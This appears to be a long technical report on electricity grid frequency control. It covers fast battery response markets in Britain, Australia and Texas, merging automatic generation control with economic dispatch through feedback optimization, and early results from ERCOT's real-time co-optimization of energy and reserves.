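These plants are not batteries, but battery plants can have the same structure, so a battery plant may take a second or more to respond even if its inverters respond in 200 ms. At the slowest site in the table, frequency could fall through most of the 0.8 Hz margin before any inverter received a new command. Inverters that measure frequency themselves avoid this delay.

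Measuring frequency takes time too. In its performance checks, NESO times a battery's response from when the battery measures the deviation. Its rules do not yet specify how to make that measurement, so a battery that filters its readings heavily could respond late and still appear on time. NESO is working on a standard.

Delay can also make a plant unstable. If a correction arrives after an oscillation has reversed, it pushes in the same direction as the error and makes the oscillation grow. In simulations by Ghimire and colleagues, a large grid-following plant was stable but poorly damped with a communication delay of 20 ms, and unstable with 40 ms. Most of the French plants operate with longer delays than that, so the threshold depends heavily on the controller's settings.

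Shortening a delay can also make a system less stable. In a simpler system from the same paper, oscillations died out with no delay, grew with a delay of 0.2 seconds, and died out again with a delay of one second. Longer gaps between updates could also restore stability. An engineer who speeds up one part of a working plant therefore has to recheck the whole control loop.

### Markets for speed

System operators now pay for fast response as a separate product. Britain has three such services. Dynamic Containment limits the fall in frequency after a sudden loss, Dynamic Moderation handles volatile periods, and Dynamic Regulation corrects smaller, continuous errors. NESO's *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)* gives their technical requirements, and the table compares them with those of similar services in Australia and Texas.

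| Service | Must start within | Full output within | Must be able to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Dynamic Containment | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 15 minutes |
| Britain: Dynamic Moderation | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 30 minutes |
| Britain: Dynamic Regulation | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 60 minutes |
| Australia: very fast frequency response | No separate limit | 1 second | Until slower services take over |
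| Texas: fast frequency response | No separate limit | 0.25 seconds after frequency reaches 59.85 Hz | 15 minutes |

Australia opened its very fast market in October 2023. Until then, its fastest service for sudden losses gave providers six seconds to respond. The Texas service works more like a switch, with providers delivering their full amount once frequency crosses the threshold.

In Britain, batteries provide all three dynamic services, although the auctions are open to other technologies. In September 2025 NESO bought an average of about 1,200 MW of Dynamic Containment to counter falls in frequency, and more than 1,600 MW for some periods. By the end of that year it was also buying around 500 MW each of Dynamic Moderation and Dynamic Regulation. About 5,000 MW of capacity takes part in the auctions, according to a NESO figure that Bell quotes, and roughly 2,000 MW of it wins a contract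 in each period.

Fast response from batteries is cheap compared with inertia. NESO sometimes has to pay to change which plants run so that the grid has enough inertia. It has proposed lowering the minimum inertia from 120 to 102 GW-seconds, which it estimates would save up to £96 million a year. In the earlier example, frequency would then fall by 0.8 Hz in 1.8 seconds instead of 2.1 seconds, which still leaves time for a battery that responds in one second.

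NESO also proposed buying another 200 MW of Dynamic Containment for about £3.2 million a year. In its model, this reduces the expected rate of frequency falls to 49.2 Hz from about one in 7 years to one in 23. The £96 million figure is less reliable, because the *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026) reports that NESO spent only £200,000 on inertia in May 2026, although plants it ran for other reasons, such as controlling voltage, would also have supplied some.

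Ofgem did not approve the plan at first and asked for more evidence. Bell agreed that Britain could run with less inertia without unduly increasing the risk, but wanted proof that Dynamic Containment works reliably in a wide range of conditions. In reply, NESO published one battery's response to a real fall in frequency in June 2025. The battery responded almost immediately, well within the time allowed. NESO says this is typical of the market, but a single anonymous record isn't enough to establish that.

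### Hornsdale and what followed

The best-known early test involved the Hornsdale Power Reserve, a battery in South Australia that Tesla built for the energy company Neoen. It opened in December 2017 as the world's largest lithium-ion battery, with 100 MW of power and 129 MWh of storage. Two weeks later, a coal unit in neighbouring Victoria tripped while producing about 560 MW. Frequency fell to about 49.8 Hz, and Hornsdale responded within a fraction of a second.

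The Hornsdale battery added only about 7 MW, a little over 1% of the loss, although news reports made much of its response. It was set to add no more than that at such a small frequency error. Other plants provided nearly all of the response that stopped the fall, but the event showed that a large battery could react quickly and automatically to a distant failure. Stronger evidence came from the battery's everyday operation. Australia's market operator, AEMO, concluded in 2018 that Hornsdale followed regulation signals faster and more precisely than conventional plants usually did.

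Neoen expanded the battery to 150 MW in 2020. In 2022 it added software that makes the inverters imitate a spinning generator, and expected this to provide the equivalent of about 2 GW-seconds of inertia. That much inertia is useful in a small region such as South Australia, but is only about 2% of Britain's proposed minimum.

Britain's first test came even sooner, when a cable importing 1,000 MW tripped less than 24 hours after Dynamic Containment launched in 2020. Relton's review of the service's first year, *A milestone moment*, reports that the 139 MW of batteries under contract responded in under a second. They covered about 14% of the loss, so other sources again made up most of it.

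By 2025 the battery fleet was large enough to replace much of the power lost in a large failure. NESO says services such as Dynamic Containment have let it lower minimum inertia while making the grid more secure, and cites a 2025 event in which three power station units failed together. The event is relevant, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the batteries.

### How long the energy lasts

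The first two seconds of the 1.8 GW example needed about 1 MWh, but replacing the whole 1.8 GW for 15 minutes would take 450 MWh. Batteries need to store a lot of energy mainly because the slower layers take minutes to find replacement power.

A 100 MW battery needs at least 25 MWh to meet the duration rule for Dynamic Containment, 50 MWh for Dynamic Moderation and 100 MWh for Dynamic Regulation. Dynamic Regulation, the slowest of the three, requires the most energy because small frequency errors can persist in one direction for a long time. Such persistent errors have drained batteries that were following fast regulation signals.

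A battery that sells response in both directions also has to keep enough room to absorb surplus power. NESO requires providers to start each contract period with a minimum amount of energy and to restore it after a response. It can reduce their payments if they don't.

Batteries recharge from the same grid they have just supported. If many recharged immediately after a failure, they would add to demand while reserves were still low.

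### Who decides

No person ever acted in this layer, so replacing a machine that responds in ten seconds with one that responds in one second takes no decision away from anyone. As in 2019, people decide beforehand how much response to hold. NESO buys the dynamic services a day ahead, using a model that estimates how far frequency could fall. During the day, the control room can use the same model to check whether it needs more. If it does, it can so far call only on an older mandatory service, which comes mostly from conventional plants, though NESO is working to let it call on the dynamic services too.

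In June 2026, NESO staff adjusted this automatic layer because unexplained changes in power had been pushing frequency outside its normal operating range of 49.8 to 50.2 Hz. From 17 June, they bought about 200–400 MW more Dynamic Containment. The batteries could limit the swings automatically, but engineers still had to find the cause.

Faster response can also make some human decisions unnecessary, rather than handing them to software. If the grid can operate safely with less inertia, control-room operators less often need to order extra plants to run.

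One battery can now serve several layers at once. In the model that Dall'Anese and colleagues use for an inverter-based plant, its target is the sum of three terms:

target = p* + z − K × Δf

The schedule p* comes from dispatch, z is the correction from AGC, and the last term is the plant's own response to frequency, scaled by the setting K. Suppose dispatch schedules 30 MW, AGC adds 5 MW, and frequency is 0.1 Hz low. With K at 200 MW/Hz, the frequency response adds 20 MW, bringing the target to 55 MW. Each term still comes from a separate calculation, so the layers have not merged, but all three draw on the same battery. If dispatch already has a 100 MW battery discharging at full power, the battery cannot increase its output for the other two.

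Battery owners have good reasons to combine services. Frequency response provided much of the income of Britain's early batteries, but competition has pushed that income down, according to ESS News' *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets* (2026). Many batteries now earn money from several markets, and one of the newly approved rules aims to stop providers from being paid twice for the same capability. About 23% of the Dynamic Regulation that NESO buys against low frequency comes from batteries that sell another dynamic service at the same time. These batteries must deliver Dynamic Regulation faster than the basic rules require. Control-room staff may also dispatch a battery by hand.

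All of this depends on software that people configure beforehand. Engineers set how strongly an inverter responds, how it filters measurements and what it does at its limits. Owners decide which services to sell and how much energy to keep in reserve. Governors had settings too, but the same inverter software can run in many batteries, so one faulty update could make them all fail in the same way. Bell recommends that NESO and the industry ensure that this software is reliable and that companies manage updates properly. Those checks have to happen before a power plant fails, because nobody has time to correct the software in the seconds that follow.

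## How can one real-time optimization do the work of two layers?

Every few minutes, dispatch sets the lowest-cost output targets for power plants. Between runs, AGC keeps the grid in balance by dividing each correction among the participating plants in fixed shares. A merged controller would do both jobs in one calculation, restoring frequency and keeping costs low as conditions change. An example with two generators shows how little this can require.

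### Two generators and 40 missing megawatts

Suppose two generators have to replace 40 MW of lost power. If the first adds p₁ megawatts and the second adds p₂, their hourly costs in dollars are:

C₁ = 0.5p₁² and C₂ = 1.5p₂²

The marginal cost, which is the cost of one more megawatt, is then p₁ for the first generator and 3p₂ for the second.

| First generator | Second generator | Total cost per hour | Marginal costs |
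|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 20 MW | $200 + $600 = $800 | $20 and $60 |
| 40 MW | 0 MW | $800 + $0 = $800 | $40 and $0 |
| 30 MW | 10 MW | $450 + $150 = $600 | $30 and $30 |

From the equal split, moving one megawatt from the second generator to the first saves almost $40 an hour. Further moves save money until both marginal costs reach $30. Producing all the power with the cheaper generator goes past that point and costs as much as the equal split.

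In the layered design, AGC restores frequency first and the next dispatch finds the cheaper split. But AGC can reach that split without waiting for dispatch. Its total correction η keeps growing while power is missing, and each generator takes a share:

p₁ = 0.75η and p₂ = 0.25η

When η reaches 40, the frequency error is gone and η stops changing. The generators have then reached the least-cost split, 30 and 10 MW, without anyone measuring the missing 40 MW or running a separate dispatch.

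Miao and Fan (2015), in *Achieving Economic Operation and Secondary Frequency Regulation Simultaneously Through Feedback Control*, showed why this works. They started from a standard method for solving the dispatch problem, which tries a price, calculates how much the generators would supply at it, and raises the price if the supply falls short. In the example, suppose each step raises the price by $0.375 for every megawatt still missing.

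| Step | Price | First generator | Second generator | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | 0 MW | 0 MW | 40 MW |
| 1 | $15 | 15 MW | 5 MW | 20 MW |
| 2 | $22.50 | 22.5 MW | 7.5 MW | 10 MW |
| 3 | $26.25 | 26.25 MW | 8.75 MW | 5 MW |
| End | $30 | 30 MW | 10 MW | 0 MW |

On a real grid, the frequency error indicates the shortage. So raising the price in proportion to the shortage is the same arithmetic as adding up the frequency error over time, which is how AGC works. The second generator's marginal cost rises three times as steeply as the first's, so it gets a third as much of the correction.

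Miao and Fan called their finding "revolutionary" for the power industry, but they supported it only with algebra, for two generators without output limits.

Fixed shares work less well when conditions change. AGC adds its correction to the last dispatch, so if the generators' marginal costs were unequal in that dispatch, they stay unequal. The shares also go out of date when one generator's fuel becomes more expensive.

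A limit on a generator's output is easier to handle than a limit on a line. If the first generator can add only 24 MW, η keeps growing until the second supplies the other 16 MW, which is the cheapest split still possible. But if the line from the first generator has room for only 24 MW, ordinary AGC still calls for 30 MW and overloads the line, because it doesn't respond to the flow there.

### Controllers as optimization algorithms

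The example illustrates a general connection between controllers and optimization, which Dall'Anese and colleagues describe two ways to use. Reverse engineering means finding the optimization problem that an existing controller solves, and forward engineering means deriving a controller from a problem. Low, Paganini and Doyle had earlier applied the same connection to the Internet, where computers slow their transmissions when links are congested. The rules they follow in effect solve the problem of dividing up the network's capacity.

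For AGC in a single area, the reverse-engineered problem is:

minimise Σ zᵢ² / (2αᵢ), subject to ACE = 0

zᵢ is the correction for plant i, and αᵢ is its share. With shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the formula treats the second generator as three times as expensive as the first, which matches the example. With equal shares, AGC still minimises a cost, but it treats the two generators as equally expensive. AGC was therefore always solving an optimization problem, though not necessarily with the real costs.

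When a grid has several areas, each area solves its own problem, and its result depends on what the others do. Dall'Anese and colleagues show that AGC settles at an equilibrium among the areas, where none can reduce its own cost by changing only its own corrections. The total cost can still be higher than necessary. If one more megawatt costs $60 in one area and $20 in the next, AGC makes the first area cover its own shortage because it has to restore the scheduled exchange.

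Trip and De Persis (2015), in *Optimal frequency regulation in nonlinear power networks including turbine-governor dynamics*, give this as a reason to merge secondary control with dispatch. They sort the distributed designs into two families. One updates prices, as in the example, and can handle output limits and many kinds of cost, but generally requires knowing how much power consumers are using. In the other, neighbouring generators compare marginal costs and adjust their output until the costs match. This avoids measuring demand, but Trip and De Persis's version can't handle limits on generators or lines.

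### Microgrids without a hierarchy

Primary control can also reach a least-cost split of generation. *Breaking the Hierarchy* (Dörfler, Simpson-Porco and Bullo, 2014) studies microgrids, which are small networks that can run disconnected from the main grid. The power sources in these microgrids connect through inverters, which respond in proportion to the frequency error, as governors do.

Suppose the two generators in the example have settings of 300 and 100 MW per hertz. A 40 MW shortage then lowers frequency by 0.1 Hz, and the generators add 30 and 10 MW. This is again the cheapest split, and they reach it without communicating.

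Dörfler and colleagues proved that the connection holds in both directions. Any least-cost dispatch within the limits can be reached by some choice of settings. Conversely, any settings that give a stable operating point within the limits minimise some set of costs. The best setting for each source is inversely proportional to how steeply its marginal cost rises.

Frequency is still 0.1 Hz low. The inverters can restore it if each adds up its own frequency error, but the final split of power then depends on where they started and what disturbed them. To fix this, each inverter divides its correction by its setting and shares the result with a few neighbours. It moves this number towards its neighbours' values while it corrects the frequency error.

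Dörfler and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated microgrid with 37 connection points and 16 sources. After demand jumped at one point, both restored frequency at about the same speed, but only the method with communication ended with equal marginal costs. That method worked even with randomly chosen controller speeds. Their proof doesn't need timescale separation (running each layer much more slowly than the one below), but it covers only small disturbances, networks without loops and perfect communication. Researchers have also tested this type of controller in the laboratory.

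### Feedback optimization, step by step

Fixed settings can't respond to an overloaded line or a change in costs. A feedback-optimization controller can, because it moves the grid towards the least-cost operating point by using live measurements in place of forecasts. It repeats a short cycle:

1. Measure the frequency, the flows across the area's borders and the flows on important lines.
2. Update the internal prices. The price of power rises while the area is short of power and falls while it has a surplus. Each line also has a price, which rises while the line is over its limit and otherwise falls towards zero.
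3. Move the set-points. If a plant's marginal cost is below its local price, raise its target. If the marginal cost is above that price, lower the target.
4. Measure again and repeat.

In simplified form, the updates are:

τ · dλ/dt = −a × ACE

τ · dμₗ/dt = b × (fₗ − Fₗ), with μₗ never below zero

τ · dpᵢ/dt = c × (λ − Σ μₗHₗᵢ − Cᵢ′(pᵢ)), with pᵢ within the plant's limits

Here λ is the price of power, μₗ is the price of line l, and Cᵢ′(pᵢ) is the marginal cost of plant i. The flow on line l is fₗ, its limit is Fₗ, and Hₗᵢ is the share of plant i's extra output that flows over line l. The constants a, b and c set how strongly each quantity reacts, and τ sets the overall speed. The last equation assumes that one extra megawatt from a plant raises its area's ACE by one megawatt.

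When these values stop changing, the area is in balance and no line is over its limit. Any plant that isn't at an output limit has a marginal cost equal to λ − Σ μₗHₗᵢ. Five-minute dispatch uses the same formula for local prices, so the two methods reach the same result.

The line in the earlier example has room for only 24 MW. If the first generator's output pushes the line over that limit, the line's price rises until the generators settle at 24 and 16 MW. The price of power is then $48 and the price of the line is $24, so the first generator's local price is the difference, $24, which equals its marginal cost. The total cost rises from $600 to $672 an hour, the lowest possible with this line.

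Conventional dispatch needs a forecast of demand and a network model to predict the flow on each line. Feedback optimization measures the flows instead. It still requires a rough estimate of how much each set-point will eventually change each flow, which engineers can calculate from a simplified model or derive from data. The calculation stays small because it doesn't include the path to the new operating point. If demand keeps changing, the least-cost point keeps moving and the controller follows slightly behind.

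Dall'Anese and colleagues set out two versions for frequency control. The more cautious one keeps dispatch unchanged and replaces only AGC's fixed shares. It computes the smallest correction, weighted by plant, that restores the balance without overloading a line. If the dispatch targets still work, the correction is zero.

In the merged version, the controller chooses the set-points and adjusts the scheduled exchanges between areas. If power costs $30 in one area and $36 in the next, the controller raises the scheduled flow from the cheaper area until the prices match or the exchange reaches its limit. Those schedules normally come from trades, agreements and market runs, so the merger would give software a decision that companies now help make. The optimization leaves out payments between areas, but operators could calculate them from the final prices.

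Several computers can share the optimization. Two neighbouring areas can agree on their exchange by sharing their internal prices, although they need a few more signals to account for each other's transmission lines. A company that pools many small batteries and solar plants could report its marginal cost and the range of power it can provide. The system operator would then request a total, and the company's own controller would divide it among the batteries and plants.

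### A one-hour test with three data centers

Dall'Anese and colleagues tested the merged version on a simulated 39-bus network. A bus is a point where lines, plants or consumers connect. The network had three areas with seven conventional generators, eight inverter-based plants and three AI data centers whose demand varied over the hour.

They compared it with a traditional design that used primary control, AGC and a forecast-based dispatch every 15 minutes. They tested both designs on the same demand and tuned both to a time constant of 21 seconds, so the merged controller didn't benefit from a faster response. The table gives frequency and ACE deviations as root-mean-square averages, which weight large deviations more heavily. It gives cost relative to a benchmark with perfect knowledge of future demand.

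| Result over one hour | Traditional design | Merged design |
|---|---|---|
| Average frequency deviation | 144 mHz | 93 mHz |
| Average area control error | 66 MW | 53 MW |
| Cost above the benchmark | $289 | $90 |

The frequency deviation fell by 35% and the excess cost by 69%. Dall'Anese and colleagues attribute the improvement to adjusting all the plants continuously, while the traditional AGC could only move conventional generators around targets that were up to 15 minutes old. Under the traditional design, the excess cost grew during each 15-minute interval, and the next dispatch only partly corrected it.

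The comparison therefore changes two things at once. Some of the improvement may come from letting inverter-based plants take part in secondary control, which a grid could do without merging any layers. The 15-minute dispatch is also a weak baseline by American standards, because US market operators already dispatch every five minutes. This small network also had much larger frequency swings than a continental grid. Even the merged design's average deviation of 93 mHz exceeds the 75 mHz threshold that Europe's system operators use to identify large deviations.

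Better coordination between separate layers might also achieve some of the savings. In *Distributed optimization decomposition for joint economic dispatch and frequency regulation*, Cai, Mallada and Wierman (2016) combined dispatch and frequency regulation in a single problem. They proved that an operator who correctly predicts how prices will change between dispatches can split this problem into a slow one and a fast one without losing anything.

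Suppose the operator expects the average price at some location over the next five minutes to be $6 per MWh higher than the price at the start. Dispatch should then treat slow plants there as $6 per MWh cheaper than they are, because their output will soon be worth more. If the operator expects no change in price, dispatch can ignore the faster layer.

The proof uses a simplified network model, and the fast layer has to use real costs and line limits, which ordinary AGC doesn't do. An operator also can't predict the price change exactly. If the operator's estimate is too low, it uses too little slow generation and has to rely more on fast plants. A merged controller doesn't have to predict the change because it can react after the change happens.

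### What a safety margin costs

The merged controller kept costs low, but it could easily exceed the grid's limits. The cheapest operating point is often exactly at a limit, for example with a line at full capacity. A controller that tracks this point closely has no margin, so any small error takes the line over its limit. The traditional design ran further from the optimum, which accidentally gave it some margin.

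The researchers then gave the merged controller stricter limits than the real ones. They measured violations in megawatt-hours, so a line that is 10 MW over its real limit for half an hour adds 5 MWh to the total.

| Design | Margin | Cost above the benchmark | Violations of the real limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | None set | $289 | 9.4 MWh |
| Merged | None | $90 | More than 9.4 MWh |
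| Merged | 3% | $111 | 8.2 MWh |
| Merged | 10% | $171 | 4.2 MWh |

A 3% margin adds $21 to the cost and brings violations below those of the traditional design. A 10% margin adds $81 and cuts violations to less than half the traditional level, while the excess cost is still 41% lower than the traditional design's. In this test, the merged design is both cheaper and safer, but only if someone chooses to add a margin.

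Older systems may contain other margins that nobody chose, and engineers trying to make a system more efficient could remove them without noticing. The optimization treats the limits as given, so it can't determine how much margin is enough. Someone has to decide how much money a lower risk of overload is worth.

### Estimating the disturbance

Merging AGC with dispatch still leaves AGC much slower than primary control. Both designs in the test had a time constant of 21 seconds, far slower than an inverter's response. AGC has to be slow because it works without a model of the grid.

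A controller with a model can act sooner. Its software runs a simulation alongside the real grid and applies the same commands to both. If the measured frequency differs from the simulated frequency, something outside the controller, such as demand, must have changed. The software adjusts its estimate of this disturbance until the simulation matches the measurements, then commands the inverters to supply the estimated amount. Because the simulation already includes the effect of earlier commands, the controller doesn't correct the same shortage twice.

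In the earlier example, a loss of 1.8 GW made frequency start to fall at 0.375 Hz per second. In a simplified version of the calculation, a controller estimates the size of the loss from that rate and the stored energy in its model. If the model wrongly assumed 144 GW-seconds of stored energy instead of 120, the controller would estimate a loss of 2.16 GW and order 360 MW too much from the batteries. A full estimator keeps correcting itself as measurements arrive, but its first commands would still be wrong.

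Dall'Anese and colleagues simulated this approach on the 39-bus network with a sudden 250 MW increase in demand. The estimator used a single frequency measurement and divided its estimate equally among five inverter-based plants, which is about 50 MW each if the estimate is correct. The plants quickly brought frequency back to its nominal value. In this design, AGC still uses the conventional generators over the following minutes to correct any remaining error and take over from the inverters.

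One measurement is enough to estimate a change in demand if the area is so tightly connected that engineers can treat all its demand as being in one place. To estimate separate changes at several places, the controller needs at least as many measurements as places.

Yousefi and Simpson-Porco extend the idea to feedback optimization in *Removing Time-Scale Separation in Feedback-Based Optimization via Estimators*. The ordinary method works best when measurements show where the grid will settle, but just after a change they show a temporary state. Yousefi and Simpson-Porco add an estimator that predicts the settled value, and the controller uses this prediction to correct its measurements instead of waiting for the grid to settle.

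For a stable linear system with an exact model and a constant disturbance, the controller can provably run at any speed without making the system unstable. If the controller and estimator are both fast enough, only the physical system's slowest process limits how quickly it recovers.

No one has an exact model of a large grid, so their second result allows the model to leave out the fastest processes. The controller's time constant τ then has to satisfy:

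τ > cε / (ε* − ε)

Here ε describes the timescale of the omitted processes (smaller means faster), and c and ε* depend on the system. If ε is one tenth of ε*, τ must be greater than c/9, and if ε is half of ε*, τ must be greater than c. The controller therefore has to be sufficiently slower than the processes missing from its model, but not slower than everything beneath it.

This speed requires more information than ordinary feedback optimization, which needs only the eventual effect of each set-point. The estimator needs a model of how the grid responds over time, and someone has to keep that model accurate as plants connect, retire or change their settings.

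Leaving a process out of the model can be dangerous if that process affects stability. Trip and De Persis found that earlier mathematical studies of merged control used, at most, a simple model of turbines and governors. When they used a more realistic one, they could guarantee stability only for a certain range of governor settings. In their simulations, ignoring that range could make the grid unstable.

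### From simulation to working grids

Feedback optimization has advanced furthest on local distribution networks. According to Dall'Anese and colleagues, researchers have tested it in experiments and deployed it on distribution feeders, the lines that deliver power to customers. The deployment they cite managed reactive power, which affects voltage, but not the balance between supply and demand. For regional networks at higher voltages, the evidence comes from simulations on models of real grids.

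All of that work assumes that frequency has already settled, so it doesn't test whether feedback optimization can safely replace AGC. The evidence for merging AGC with dispatch, and for restoring frequency with a disturbance estimator, comes from theory and simulations. Texas has merged a different pair of decisions in a working market, choosing energy and reserves together in real time since December 2025.

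Some of the theory is also unfinished. Dall'Anese and colleagues leave open the exact conditions under which their line-aware version of AGC is stable. Communication delays and gaps between measurements cause further problems, especially for plants with many inverters.

Engineers also have little room to experiment on large grids. Dall'Anese and colleagues describe the grid as a legacy system that "can never be switched off", so any new controller has to work alongside the old ones throughout the transition. They suggest testing new designs on isolated microgrids first and treating the transition as a research problem of its own.

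Merging AGC with dispatch could also change what people can check. A controller that adjusts its set-points continuously never produces a finished solution for an approval step like PJM's. People could still set its limits, margins and cost data in advance, and switch it off if it went wrong.

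## What changed when Texas merged its energy and reserve decisions?

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, used to decide separately which plants would produce energy and which would hold reserve. Since 5 December 2025, it has made both decisions in a single calculation every five minutes, an approach called real-time co-optimization. Automatic generation control (AGC) still runs separately in the layer below, so this merger is narrower than the one Dall'Anese and colleagues simulated, but it operates in a real market with more than 1,400 generating units.

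### Reserves assigned a day ahead

Before the reform, ERCOT bought reserves in its day-ahead market, which already chose energy and reserves together using forecasts. A company that sold reserve had to supply the megawatts it sold and assigned them to its own plants. The next day, the five-minute dispatch treated those assignments as fixed and chose only how much energy each plant should produce. *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (Drake, 2026) points out that the real-time market could not compare a megawatt's value as energy with its value as reserve. If a company couldn't deliver its reserve, ERCOT held a supplementary auction to replace it.

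The old software also modelled each battery as two resources, a generator when discharging and a consumer when charging, and owners submitted separate offers for each. If a battery switched from charging at 50 MW to discharging at 100 MW, the software had to represent that single 150 MW change as a 50 MW cut in demand plus a 100 MW increase in generation.

The new software treats a battery as one device whose output can be negative, and accounts for how much energy the battery has stored. The day-ahead market still awards reserves, but the five-minute calculation can now move them to other plants.

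### A two-plant example

Suppose plant A produces energy for $40 per MWh and plant B for $70. Each has 100 MW of capacity. Demand is 120 MW, the grid needs 50 MW of reserve, and holding reserve has no direct cost.

| | Plant A | Plant B | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fixed on A | 50 MW energy, 50 MW reserve | 70 MW energy | $2,000 + $4,900 = $6,900 |
| Chosen jointly | 100 MW energy | 20 MW energy, 50 MW reserve | $4,000 + $1,400 = $5,400 |

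Both arrangements meet the same demand and hold the same reserve. Moving the reserve to plant B lets the cheaper plant produce 50 MW more, which saves $30 on each megawatt-hour, or $1,500 an hour.

With a perfect forecast, the day-ahead market would also have put the reserve on plant B. Joint dispatch saves money when something changes overnight, such as a plant's availability or the wind. It can also help when a transmission line is full, because the software can move reserve away from a plant on the side that needs power and use that plant for energy.

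### What reserve is worth

Sometimes there isn't enough capacity for both energy and reserve. If demand in the example rises to 160 MW, the two plants have only 40 MW left for reserve, which is 10 MW too little. The software then prices the shortfall using a reserve demand curve, which gives the value of each additional megawatt of reserve. That value is high when reserve is scarce and falls as it becomes plentiful.

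Suppose the curve values the next megawatt of reserve at $200 for the hour. Serving one more megawatt of demand would cost $70 at plant B and use up reserve worth $200, so the energy price is $270 and the reserve price is $200. Plant B's owner therefore earns $200 above cost whether the plant produces the megawatt or holds it in reserve, and has no financial reason to resist the software's choice.

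The curve also determines how much the software will pay to avoid a shortage. Suppose a factory offers to reduce its consumption for $300 per MWh. Each megawatt it gives up saves $70 at plant B and restores one megawatt of reserve, for a net cost of $230. The software pays the factory if the curve values that reserve at $250, but leaves the shortage in place if the value is $200. Nobody has to approve that choice at the time, because the people who set the curve have in effect already made it.

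ERCOT previously had a single curve for reserves, which it used to calculate an extra shortage payment on top of the energy price. According to Potomac Economics' *ERCOT IMM Monthly Report to PUCT* (2026), the energy price now includes the shortage value directly. ERCOT also now has a separate curve for each of its five types of reserve. Sheldon (2026), in *6 Months in Review*, an analysis for the data company Yes Energy, explains that these curves rank the reserves. In a shortage, the software first gives up non-spinning reserve, the slowest type, and then contingency reserve. This protects more specialised types, such as the regulation that AGC uses.

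Sheldon reports that the software has been buying more non-spinning reserve than ERCOT planned, partly because of the new curve for that reserve and partly because of rules on how long reserves must last. Non-spinning reserve was the only type whose average day-ahead price was higher after the reform than a year earlier. ERCOT plans to review the shapes of all the curves.

*Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (McDonald, 2026), by the independent market monitor, found minimal shortage pricing since the launch. Texas had plenty of spare capacity, so real shortages have barely tested how the software chooses what to give up.

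### Eight years from request to launch

In 2017 the Public Utility Commission of Texas directed ERCOT and the market monitor to assess merging energy and reserve decisions, according to ERCOT's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B)* (2025). Both produced studies in 2018, and the commission ordered the project in 2019. ERCOT later expanded it to include the new battery model. In September 2025, Mereness told ERCOT's board that the market trials from May to August had gone well (*Real-Time Co-optimization Update*, 2025). Live system-wide tests were due in September and October.

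The launch went smoothly apart from two software faults in the first week, which ERCOT (2026) described in its review of December. One distorted day-ahead prices for batteries on 6 December, and ERCOT corrected them. The other left some reserve trades out of the records that later calculations used. ERCOT fixed this second fault on 10 December but could not work out what the prices should have been.

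Late on 5 March 2026, a database problem prevented two consecutive dispatch runs (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT (2025) also recorded two such failures in October 2025, under the old design.

ERCOT also postponed its day-ahead results nine times in June because the software took too long to find a solution (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT had tightened the solver's accuracy requirements after the launch, which may have contributed.

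### Reserves that moved and lines that filled

Drake reported in March 2026 that the software often moved day-ahead reserve awards to different plants in real time, especially for regulation. ERCOT measures this by adding up the reductions in plants' awards. If a plant wins 100 MW of reserve a day ahead and provides only 60 MW in real time, 40 MW has moved. Increases count as zero, so each move is counted only once.

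These moves suggest that the day-ahead choice was often no longer the cheapest. They don't show how much money the software saved, because moving reserve between two plants with nearly equal costs saves almost nothing.

Batteries also provided a larger share of contingency reserve, replacing some of what came from gas plants, hydropower and customers who can reduce their demand. Their share of non-spinning reserve fell slightly, replaced by coal plants, gas plants and these customers, all of which can provide it for longer.

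The software's choices still depend on the prices owners ask. On launch day, battery owners offered about as much capacity as usual but at substantially higher prices, according to Grid Status' *RTC+B, 60 Days Later in ERCOT* (2026). Grid Status' analysts think the owners wanted compensation for the risk of missing a sudden price spike. Gas turbines became cheaper by comparison and won more of the contingency reserve.

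ERCOT also expected co-optimization to relieve crowded transmission lines. Drake found that fewer line limits affected the dispatch than in November 2025, the last full month under the old system. But this count doesn't measure the cost of congestion. ERCOT measures that cost with congestion rent, which multiplies the flow on each full line by the value of extra capacity there. In December, congestion rent reached its highest level since April 2025, so the lower count is weak evidence that congestion became cheaper.

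### Forecast savings and observed prices

When the new system launched, ERCOT (2025) projected that it would save more than $1 billion a year. An earlier ERCOT study had estimated $2.5–6.4 billion. Reviews published by August 2026 cover only the new system's first months, and they don't measure the savings directly. McDonald's August 2026 presentation covers the market in 2025, which includes only 27 days of the new system.

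Sheldon gives the most detailed price comparison. It covers December 2025 to June 2026 and the same months a year earlier, excluding the January winter storm.

| Average energy price | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time market | $30.20 per MWh | $26.69 per MWh | −11.6% |
| Day-ahead market | $30.99 per MWh | $26.19 per MWh | −15.5% |

The real-time price drop of $3.51 per MWh is a poor measure of what the reform saved. A lower price partly moves money from plant owners to buyers, while the $1,500 in the two-plant example is a real reduction in the cost of production. Changes other than the reform may also have affected the price. Applied to the roughly 40,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) Texas generates in a typical month, the drop would save buyers about $140 million a month, which is more than ERCOT's launch forecast, but that total has the same two problems.

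Solar power's share of generation rose by about five percentage points between the two periods, which would lower prices under either design. Electricity was also getting cheaper relative to natural gas before the reform. McDonald calculates that the ratio of electricity prices to gas prices fell by 28% in 2025, and that year was almost over when the reform took effect. Co-optimization may be lowering prices, as Sheldon concludes, but this comparison can't separate its effect from those of solar growth and the earlier price trend.

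Leaving out the storm keeps the weather from distorting the results, but also removes some of the hours when a good choice between energy and reserves is most valuable. A stronger test would run the old and new calculations on the same days' offers and compare the costs. The market monitor's 2018 study did this by simulating co-optimization for 2017, and ERCOT now has the data to do the reverse by simulating the old method for days since the change.

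### The January storm

Winter Storm Fern was the new system's first serious test. On the evening of 25 January 2026, ERCOT issued an emergency notice after losing generation and having transmission problems around San Antonio and Houston (ERCOT, 2026). Congestion rent came to about $123 million over three days.

Contingency reserve averaged $7.45 per MWh in January's day-ahead market but only $0.97 in the real-time market. This suggests that the state as a whole had enough spare capacity and that the main difficulty was getting power to the right places. The software could help by moving reserves around, but operators also managed congestion manually during the storm, which accounted for 233 hours of extra plant operation.

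### Did operators order fewer plants to run?

ERCOT expected the reform to reduce manual work. Operators had been activating reserves and swapping reserve obligations between plants by hand, and the new software does much of this automatically. ERCOT also expected to issue fewer reliability unit commitments, which are orders to run plants that their owners had not planned to run.

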